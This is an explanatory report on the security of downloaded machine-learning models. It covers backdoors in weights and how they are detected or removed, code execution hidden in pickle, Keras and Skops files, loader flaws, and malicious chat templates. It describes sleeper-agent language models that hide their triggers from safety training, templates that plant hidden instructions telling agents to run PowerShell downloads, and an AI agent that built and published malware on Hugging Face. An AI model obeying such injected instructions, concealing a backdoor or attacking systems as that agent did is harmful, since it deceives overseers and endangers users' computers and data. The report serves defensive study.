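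The backdoor in Ji and colleagues' altered Inception-v3 is hard to find because its trigger is one unaltered photograph of a skin lesion, not a small pattern that moves every picture into the attacker's chosen class. Zhu, Ning and colleagues note that existing detection schemes fail on backdoors of this kind because the schemes depend on reconstructing a trigger or on the trigger having strong features. A developer who happened to test that photograph would see one wrong answer that looked like any other mistake.

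### Pruning, unlearning and distillation

Pruning means switching off some of a network's units so that they always output zero. Large networks have many units that contribute little on normal inputs, and a backdoor often relies on these units. Fine-Pruning, a method from 2018, switches off the units that matter least for clean pictures and then fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that fine-tuning alone may leave dormant backdoor units almost unchanged.

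A developer who has reconstructed the trigger can choose more precisely which units to switch off, by finding those that respond to it most strongly. For traffic signs, Wang and colleagues switched off 30% of the units in the second-to-last layer, which reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero and accuracy by about five percentage points. The same approach cut the accuracy of the 1,283-person face recogniser from 97.6% to 81.4%, because that layer had only 160 units and the backdoor and normal recognition used the same ones. Pruning an earlier layer solved this. Pruning also depends on reconstructing the trigger accurately. In the face model where the search had found a different shortcut, switching off 30% of the units mostly blocked that shortcut, but the attackers' own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

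Unlearning gave better results. Wang and colleagues took a sample of clean training pictures, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on this sample for one pass. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. For comparison, they also trained the model on clean pictures alone.

| Model | Attack success before | After unlearning | After training on clean pictures only |
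|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces (65 people) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces (2,622 people), square trigger | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces (2,622 people), watermark trigger | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

The last two backdoors depended on a few specific units, which clean training easily reset. The attacker had trained the other four into the network with poisoned pictures, and clean training barely affected them. Unlearning worked on all six, but for most models the sample contained a tenth of the original training set, which is more than 37,000 pictures for the 1,283-person recogniser. Someone with only a downloaded model and a little data of their own might not do as well.

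Distillation replaces the suspect network with a new one, which the developer trains to imitate the original's outputs on clean inputs, hoping it will learn the useful behaviour without being exposed to the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this for image feature extractors. The method needs enough varied data to reproduce what the original could do, so it is poorly suited to a developer with ten pictures per class. It is also safe only if the developer controls the process. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that uses distillation to pass a backdoor from a small language model to a large one, with a success rate close to 100%.

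Yao and colleagues tested four defences against a latent backdoor in a face recogniser, and only one worked. Neural Cleanse failed as described above. Fine-Pruning began to weaken the attack only after removing a quarter of the units, and accuracy eventually fell below 11.5%. Blurring each picture can disrupt a carefully designed trigger, but blurring enough to reduce the attack's success rate below 20% also reduced accuracy below 65%. Retraining more layers than the publisher recommended, including some before the backdoor, did work.

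Retraining more layers can reduce accuracy when data is scarce, so Yao and colleagues suggest first estimating how early in the network an attacker could plant a backdoor, for example by trying the attack on the downloaded model. But the backdoor that Ji and colleagues planted in Inception-v3 survived fine-tuning of every layer, so retraining does not always work.

Removal can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. *Sleeper Agents*, a study summarised by Reese and colleagues, trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. Adversarial training, meant to find and correct it, sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

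### The undetectability theorem

Further work may improve detection methods, but only up to a limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test will find.

Their definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier h, with an attacker's, which produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. The key lets the attacker turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Undetectability is called white-box if the tester has the weights and black-box if it doesn't.

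The black-box result applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that reads part of each input as a digital signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Checking a signature is easy, but producing a valid one requires the secret key. Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. But a tester who has the weights may be able to see the extra component, so this result threatens customers of a closed service more than people who download open weights.

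The white-box result is stronger but covers much simpler networks. One of them, for random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer and computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Honest training draws the hidden weights gᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from another distribution, which looks random but contains a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard enough to use as the basis for quantum-resistant encryption. The attacker can use the prescribed training program and data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

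Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. This is right in the sense that no scanner can certify every model as clean, but the theorem does not show that the backdoors in real models are undetectable. Inception-v3 and modern language models learn the weights in their hidden layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box construction a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also note that existing defences can probably detect backdoors planted by data poisoning.

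### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan worked on both the 2022 theorem and this response to it.

The starting point is an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, say 90, and asks for 37 + 90, which is 27, and 45 − 90, which is 55. The user then asks for 27 + 55 and gets 82, the right answer. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. If an attacker had planted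 a wrong answer for 37 + 45, it would almost never matter, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum.

The technique works because the known structure of addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Their results hold however the attacker built the model, but they depend on assumptions about the task. Nobody has a formula that turns one mole photograph into several unrelated ones whose diagnoses together determine the diagnosis of the original. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

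The 2022 paper proposed a more widely applicable defence, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This blocks a backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. The 2024 paper explains how an attacker can defeat this defence by corrupting the model's answers on all inputs close to the chosen input.

Another reply, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attack works only if ordinary training on those examples teaches the model a rule for which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

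Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the sequence, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. When the rule depended on all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, neither did better than guessing.

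The result doesn't help much with a newly downloaded model, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. An existing reconstruction method could supply these examples when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but it usually failed with ten. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as Ji and colleagues did, and anyone who publishes a model can do that.

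### Detection results in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of backdoor detection so far is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2019 and reported on in January 2026. In each round, research teams wrote scanners that received a mixture of clean and backdoored models and estimated the probability that each had a backdoor. The organisers came to rank scanners mainly by AUC, the chance that a scanner scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. Scanners that reconstruct triggers were arguably the most successful, and the table shows the range of their best results across rounds.

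| Type of model | Years | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–2022 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Language tasks such as question answering | 2021–2022 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

A scanner with an AUC of 0.92 can still miss many backdoored models. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with equal variance, a scanner with that AUC that wrongly flags 5% of clean models will catch only about 63% of backdoored ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more but also cause more false alarms.

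Some scanner alarms come from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are weaknesses that a model develops without any attacker. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. When a scanner flags such a model, the fault is real, but it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

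The perfect score for language models came partly from BAIT, a scanner that reconstructs the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to give a fixed response, such as a malicious command, the model tends to complete that response when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words it generates next. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. But the test included only about 60 clean models, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even a scanner that flagged none of them could have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5%.

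These backdoors were also relatively easy to find. Most of the backdoored models in BAIT's test had learned to produce one fixed text of 5 to 20 words, while an agent that leaks customers' data will write something different each time. Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" despite the perfect scores, because attackers can use abstract ideas or the context of a conversation as triggers, and there are far too many possible inputs to search. They also consider complete removal an unsolved problem, since a defender cannot be sure that a repaired model is clean.

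The organisers made every language-model round by fine-tuning existing models, because training new ones would have cost too much. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection much easier, since a scanner can compare the weights with the original's. Anyone who downloads an altered copy of a well-known model can make the same comparison if they can get the original and have good reason to trust it.

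## Code hidden in model files

A model file can run hidden code when a user opens it, even if the model's weights are sound. The attacker targets the user's computer rather than the model's outputs. A mole classifier could give the right diagnosis every time while code in its file sent the clinic's passwords to the attacker. Security researchers call this arbitrary code execution because the attacker can run any program with the permissions of the person who loaded the model.

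Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, studied how five popular machine-learning toolkits save and load models. They sort file formats by two questions:

- Does the file hold code or data? A code-based format stores instructions for rebuilding the model, while a data-based format stores a description of it.
- Does the file hold the whole model or only its weights? A whole model loads with a single command. With weights alone, the user also needs code that defines the layers and how they connect.

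Digregorio and colleagues left out safetensors and GGUF (a format for running language models on personal computers) because the toolkits' official documentation does not cover them. The same two questions apply to both formats.

| Format | Code or data | Whole model or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Code | Whole model |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | A pickle file, read by a restricted loader | Weights |
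| Keras (.keras files) | Data, with optional Python code | Whole model |
| Skops, for the scikit-learn toolkit | Data | Whole model |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data describing a graph of operations | Whole model |
| ONNX | Data describing a graph of operations | Whole model, mainly for running it |
| Safetensors | Data | Weights |
| GGUF | Data, plus a small script called a chat template | Weights and settings, for software that already knows the network's design |

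### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's standard way of saving an object to a file. It has to cope with almost any object a programmer might invent, so a pickle file is more than a list of values. It is a series of instructions, and Python rebuilds the object by carrying them out one at a time. Most of them are harmless, such as "start a list" or "add the number 0.7 to it". But Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a particular function, so pickle also has instructions for fetching a function by name and calling it. A malicious file uses these as follows:

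1. The user's program asks Python to load the file, and Python starts carrying out the instructions.
2. One instruction names a function to fetch. In an honest file this might be PyTorch's function for building a table of weights, but the attacker names one that runs operating-system commands.
3. The next instructions supply the attacker's command and call the function, so the command runs.
4. Python continues with the rest of the file and produces a working model.

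A command hidden in a model file runs before the user has a model to inspect, so testing the model's accuracy or scanning its weights for backdoors comes too late to stop it.

PyTorch's weights-only mode still reads pickle files, but its loader accepts only tensors (blocks of numbers, such as a layer's weights) and simple values. It does not fetch other functions, so the attack fails at step 2. The user then has to get the code for the network's structure from somewhere else, and faces the same risk again if that code also comes from a stranger.

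Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions. The file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. For the last layer of Inception-v3, the header would describe a table of 1,000 × 2,048 numbers of 32 bits each, which takes up 8,192,000 bytes. The loader copies those bytes into memory as numbers. If an attacker put a program there instead, the loader would treat it as 2,048,000 weights. A safetensors loader could still have a programming error that an attacker could exploit, but an attack through pickle doesn't need one, because calling functions is a normal part of how pickle works.

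Düzgün notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) that the loader also rejects any file that its tensors do not fill exactly. This prevents anyone from attaching extra data to the end. An attacker could still hide a program inside the weights. EvilModel, a 2021 study, did this by writing malware into the lowest bits of each weight, which hardly affect its value. But this malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

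### When a data format behaves like code

Safetensors is safe mainly because it can describe so little. A format that describes a whole model has to specify what each layer does, and the loader has to turn that description into working code. The risk depends on what the loader is allowed to build.

TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX both store a network as a graph of operations, but they allow different operations. TensorFlow's developers warn that loading an untrusted SavedModel is insecure. Digregorio and colleagues cite the TensorAbuse attack, which uses TensorFlow's own operations to read files and send network messages while the model runs. ONNX allows only a limited set of predefined operations, although users can extend it with outside libraries. Scikit-learn's developers call ONNX their "most secure solution" but recommend it only for running finished models, so it is less useful to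 a developer who wants to fine-tune a pretrained model.

Keras and Skops are designed to be both flexible and safe. A .keras file is a ZIP archive with a description of the network in JSON, a plain-text data format. Keras's Lambda layers can contain any Python code, so Keras has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks such code from loading. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer replacement for pickle. Skops also uses JSON, and it loads only types of object that are on its trusted list or that the user has approved.

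Digregorio and colleagues read through the source code of both and found three flaws in each. All six let a malicious file run code of the attacker's choice.

The simplest Keras flaw let attackers run code without a Lambda layer. The JSON description gives the Python module and function for each layer, and Keras hardly checked these names. An attacker could list a function that runs operating-system commands in place of a layer, and Keras would call it while assembling the network. Version 3.9 fixed this by accepting only names from a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

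Attackers could still get around that fix, because some of Keras's own functions are dangerous and a Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name without containing any code. The researchers made a file that used one of Keras's internal functions to turn off safe mode during loading, then used others, including the loading function, to run code without that protection. A researcher at the software security company JFrog independently reported a related flaw that let a model download files. Keras's developers responded by restricting which objects a file could refer to and blocking several internal functions.

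The third Keras flaw involved HDF5, an older file format that Keras still supports. If a user loaded an HDF5 file with safe mode on, Keras silently ignored the setting, so an ordinary malicious Lambda layer would run.

One kind of entry in a Skops file specifies a module, a class and an attribute to access. The safety check covered only the module and class, but the loader also used the attribute. An attacker could therefore start from a harmless, trusted object and move from attribute to attribute until they reached Python's built-in functions for running code.

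For another kind of entry, Skops checked the module and class names together, but the loader ignored the module name and always took the function from one particular Python module. A name that looked like part of a normal scikit-learn model could therefore pass the check and make the loader call a different function. Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws by making the check match what the loader does.

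The last flaw was in the Skops tool for writing a model's documentation. If the model file was not a ZIP archive, the tool silently switched to joblib, a loader based on pickle. It checked the file's contents but not its name, so an attacker could give a pickle file the extension .skops and the user would have no reason to suspect it. Since version 0.13.0, the tool uses joblib only with the user's explicit permission.

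Google's security team first declined to fix the HDF5 flaw and told Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier that developers promise to defend by fixing any way through it. The team said a truly safe mode isn't possible in Python for this purpose because "models are code". It also stressed that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who disagreed and extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3.

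Google's statement is true of formats that can describe almost any Python object, but not of every model file. A safetensors file, for example, contains nothing to run. Safe mode is still worth leaving on because it blocks the attacks its developers know about, but it can't make a file from a stranger trustworthy.

Fixes also help only the people who install them. Keras 3.9, which included the first fix, was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release, but the second and third most downloaded versions both dated from 2023 and had 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

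### Python code from the repository

A file that holds only weights can be used only with separate code that defines the network's structure. For well-known designs, that code is already in a library such as Hugging Face's transformers. For a new design, the publisher can put Python files in the same repository as the weights and specify in the model's configuration file which of them the library should use.

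Running code from a model's repository is as risky as running any other program from a stranger, so the transformers library requires the user to turn on an option called trust_remote_code. With the option off, the library should refuse to run that code. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub, routinely runs loading code from the model's repository.

In 2026, researchers found several ways to make Hugging Face's libraries run outside code even with the option off. The most serious was in transformers. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* explains that one field in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run Python code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that the field could name any repository on Hugging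 Face as the source. The user only had to load the model with the standard command, and saw no warning.

INCIBE and Pluto Security disagree about who was at risk. INCIBE lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, while Pluto Security lists only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers that also had the kernels package. Pluto Security's account is more convincing because Pluto Security found the flaw and identifies the release that introduced the faulty code. According to its dates, the flaw was present from August 2025 until March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that the flaw affected even organisations that followed Hugging Face's security advice by turning the option off to examine unfamiliar models safely.

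A second flaw in transformers involved a model called LightGlue. According to the vulnerability record *CVE-2026-5241* (GCVE, 2026), part of the loading process read the value of trust_remote_code from the model's own configuration file. An attacker could set it to "true" there and override the user's choice.

Diffusers, another Hugging Face library, had a group of flaws that the company Zafran Security described in July. They resembled the ones in Skops, because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains two of them:

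- When the user hadn't asked for any custom code, the loader turned the empty setting into a filename and ran the file if the repository contained one with that name. The safety check did not look for it.
- The library fetched information from the repository twice, once for the check and once for loading. An attacker who changed the configuration between the two requests could pass the check with a clean version and then supply a malicious one.

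The gap between the requests was only about 0.3 seconds, and the trick worked only on a user's first download of a model. But Zafran pointed out that the owner of a popular repository could briefly switch to a malicious version and reach anyone downloading it at that moment. One of the other variants skipped the check entirely for a copy already on the user's computer. Diffusers gets about seven million downloads a month. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

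Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented any of these attacks, because the malicious code was not in the weights file. Safetensors files are safe to open, but other files in the same repository may not be.

### Chat templates

Language models come with another small piece of code, called a chat template. A model reads one continuous text, so the software running it has to combine the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any standing instructions into that text. The required layout differs between models, and the template produces the right one before every reply. GGUF files store the template alongside the weights. Models in safetensors or PyTorch formats usually have it in a separate file.

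The template's script normally runs in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. However, an attacker can still do harm from inside the engine, because the template writes text that the model reads. A malicious template can add a sentence to the conversation without the user seeing it. For example, it could instruct a clinic's chatbot to tell every patient that they don't need a follow-up appointment.

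*BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, in which the attacker edits the template so that it adds an instruction to the end of the system prompt. This requires no training or changes to the weights. The result looks much like a backdoor in the network, and the template can add the instruction only when a trigger phrase appears. But comparing the weights with the original model's would not reveal the attack, and further training would not change the template.

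Template attacks are easier to find and remove than backdoors in weights, because a template is text that a developer can read or replace with one they trust. But few people would think to look at the template, since the software loads it automatically.

Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that instructions can be hidden in GGUF templates. Düzgün also cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues, who tested the attack on 18 models with four programs that run them. Their tests included triggers and attempts to hijack an AI agent's tools. In November 2026, Düzgün found attackers using the method on Hugging Face.

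### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's security project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Malspark found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Together, the models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

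An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, which had 1,488 and 458 downloads. On 22 November it created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two offered "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. Both contained a Windows program hidden after the weights.

A GGUF file can hold extra data after its tensors because its header lists where each tensor begins and ends. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only those parts and ignore anything that follows, so the models worked normally. In one file, the attacker added half a megabyte of filler after the program, enough to evade a scanner that checks only the last few kilobytes. In the other, they compressed the program so that it no longer had the patterns scanners use to recognise Windows software.

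The hidden program could not start by itself, and the chat templates were still clean on 25 November. On 26 November, the attacker replaced both templates with versions that added a hidden instruction, in French, for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows. If the user copied and ran that line, it would extract the program from the model file on their disk and start it. About nine hours later, the attacker replaced the templates again so that the command searched all of the user's folders for the model file instead of one fixed folder.

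The program, called ollie, lets an attacker control the computer remotely. It steals passwords from web browsers but, according to Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), cannot read those protected by a newer form of encryption in Chrome. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets and can record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. When the computer is idle, it mines cryptocurrency for the attacker. It marks itself as essential to Windows, so shutting it down crashes the computer.

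The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen model, with 482 downloads in total, and advertised them to computer security professionals. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction that any agent with access to PowerShell should download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

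The evidence doesn't support the claim of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and loading one of these models doesn't infect a computer. A person or an agent has to run the command, and it is unknown how many did. People who downloaded the Mir2k models before 26 November have the hidden program but not the template that triggers it. The download count kept rising after the report and reached 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled the repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

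On 29 November, Cornelißen confirmed that all five were disabled but found a copy of a timdedid model still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. It had 173 downloads, and its digital fingerprint matched the malicious file's. Removing a model from one site does not remove copies on other sites or on users' computers.

Five repositories among more than three million is a tiny share, but the count covers only malicious GGUF models still online on one day. It would exclude, for example, any that Hugging Face had already disabled.

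### An AI agent that published malware

Hugging Face had disabled a different set of malicious repositories two days before Malspark's scan. JFrog's report *The Agent That Robbed Itself* concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested them. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent was ARTEX, a system for attacking computers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

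On 24 November, the agent published what appeared to be a fine-tuned version of Llama, a popular language model. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, which had three ways to start:

- The configuration file pointed to malicious Python files in the repository. These would run if the user had turned on trust_remote_code.
- Two pickle files contained the same code. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block it, because weights-only mode is on by default.
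- The chat template tried to break out of the template engine and run commands directly. The restricted engine in transformers prevents this, but some servers use an unrestricted one.

The program sent the stolen data to another repository on Hugging Face, so a company that uses Hugging Face models may see nothing unusual in the traffic. The agent's own computer was the first to run the program. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested its model and, in doing so, published its own OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks. The list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server, which tricks people into giving away their passwords.

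The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how loading software would respond. Five hours after the first model, it published another that contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for this model because there was no pickle file to inspect. The code searched for the folders and database settings of what seemed to be one company's system for running models.

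Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. The attack was carelessly executed, and up-to-date software with default settings would have blocked all three routes. But one agent tried several methods within a day and changed its approach, which suggests that attempts like this will be easy to repeat.

### What each choice prevents

The safest format a developer can use depends partly on what they need to do with the model, because the formats that store the least are also the least convenient.

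| Choice | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle without restrictions | Nothing | Any program the file's author chooses, as soon as the file opens |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Function calls hidden in the weights file | Malicious code for the network's structure |
| Keras with safe mode, or Skops | The attacks its developers know about | New flaws, and old flaws in versions that users haven't updated |
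| TensorFlow SavedModel | Pickled Python code | Operations that read files or use the network |
| ONNX | Operations outside a limited set | Outside libraries that add operations |
| Safetensors | Code in the weights file and extra data at its end | Python files, configuration files and chat templates in the same repository |
| GGUF | Programs that start when the model loads | Hidden text from the template, and programs stored after the weights |

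A clinic that wants to build on Inception-v3 can easily choose the strictest option, because the common toolkits already include code for the network's structure. The clinic needs only the weights, which it can load from a safetensors file without running any code from the repository. A language-model developer also has to check the template, which comes with even a model whose structure is familiar. In both cases, the network itself could still contain a backdoor, because a safetensors file can hold Ji and colleagues' altered weights as easily as Google's originals.

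## How common unsafe models are and what scanning catches

Published counts of unsafe models on Hugging Face range from five to more than 50,000, mostly because people count different things. A count may include every model that:

- is in a format that could carry code, such as pickle
- triggers a warning from a scanner
- contains code that someone has shown to be malicious
- has harmed a person who used it

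### From risky formats to real victims

Formats that can carry code are common. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024) examined 705,991 model repositories and found that over 55% of the models used pickle or a format built on it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in only 9.3%. Safetensors has probably replaced pickle in many new models, but the two studies are hard to compare because the earlier one included old and unpopular models. Some important models still use pickle. The most popular one found in *DITTO* had 7.2 million downloads a month.

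Warnings are less common. Protect AI scans Hugging Face's models, and had covered 1.41 million repositories by April 2025. *4M Models Scanned* reports that these scans found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per flagged model. Protect AI flags a model for being able to run code "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. This is a reasonable policy for a security company, but it makes the total a poor measure of how many attackers there are. In an earlier scan of over 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run code.

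Proven malicious models are rare. Zhao and colleagues found 91 by running a detector for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. These models and nine malicious dataset scripts dated from March 2022 to June 2024, so the count doesn't show how many attackers published in those three months. The 91 include harmless demonstrations by researchers, which can be hard to tell from attacks. One account had published ten models labelled as being for research use, but loading them gave someone else remote control of the computer.

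Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models, about one per 7,800 repositories. At that rate, the repositories Protect AI scanned would contain about 180, or roughly one for every 280 of the 51,700 models it flagged. The two counts are therefore compatible, though the estimate is rough because Zhao and colleagues' detector may have missed some malicious models.

The confirmed cases from late 2026 are also few. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models in November, and JFrog traced 13 repositories to one AI agent. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories in Düzgün's scan held GGUF files, so the five are about one in 45,000. But these lists are incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes fake copies of the language model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency for an attacker, including one of the most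 popular copies, which contained no neural network.

Some large counts of malicious content on Hugging Face do not involve model files. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are web pages that host small applications, to advertise fake game cheats.

None of these sources reports how many people were harmed. Download counts don't show whether the malware ran. The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that there were none, because someone whose passwords are stolen may never connect the theft to a model.

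### How hub scanners work

A scanner has to judge a file without running the code inside it. The simplest way is to look for signatures, which are patterns of bytes from known malware. Hugging Face does this with ClamAV, a general antivirus program that isn't designed to find malicious code written specially for a model file.

Other scanners use lists of functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face also uses, reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and compares every function the file would import with lists of safe and dangerous functions. ModelScan, a free tool from Protect AI, relies mainly on a list of forbidden functions, so it can miss a dangerous function that is unlisted. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, has a list of permitted functions and flags all others, including many harmless ones.

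Lists of functions work badly when a function has both good and bad uses. Python's getattr, for example, fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a function that runs operating-system commands, but many harmless models use it to look up their own functions. Zhao and colleagues found that getattr accounted for 91% of the risky function uses in models and dataset scripts, and they found no abuse of it.

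JFrog (2025) reported that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false alarms, many caused by getattr. JFrog judged the alarms itself and sells a competing scanner, so it had an interest in a high number. But Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their sample of popular repositories, where Hugging Face had marked 21 pickle files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". They inspected the 21 by hand and found them all harmless. Popular models are less likely to be malicious than obscure ones, so the false-alarm rate across the whole hub could be lower.

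Data-flow analysis tries to solve this problem by looking at what the code does with a function. The detector that Zhao and colleagues built, MalHug, works roughly as follows:

1. Unpack the model file and translate any suspicious instructions back into readable Python.
2. Mark the places where the code obtains something sensitive, such as the computer's settings, and the places where it could do harm, such as a function that sends data over the internet.
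3. Trace whether anything sensitive reaches a place where it could do harm.
4. Search separately for known attack patterns, such as commands that give an outsider control of the computer.

A program may have a good reason to read the user's name, but it is much more suspicious if it then sends the name to an unknown server.

Even a careful analysis of one file can miss an attack that spans several files. JFrog describes a model that Hugging Face's scanners had marked safe, even though loading it made the user's computer download and open a second, malicious model.

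### Eleven test files

Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners with the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. Several weeks after the flaws became public, and with the company's permission, they uploaded a working attack for each one without trying to hide the code. For comparison, they also uploaded four harmless Keras models and one with a malicious Lambda layer. Hugging Face's final label for a model is the most serious verdict from any of its scanners.

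| Test file | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, with an operating-system function in place of a layer | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, with internal functions that turn off safe mode | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer, old HDF5 format | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer, current format | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
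| Skops, two files that get past its type checks | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file renamed as .skops | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer, both formats | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer, both formats | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

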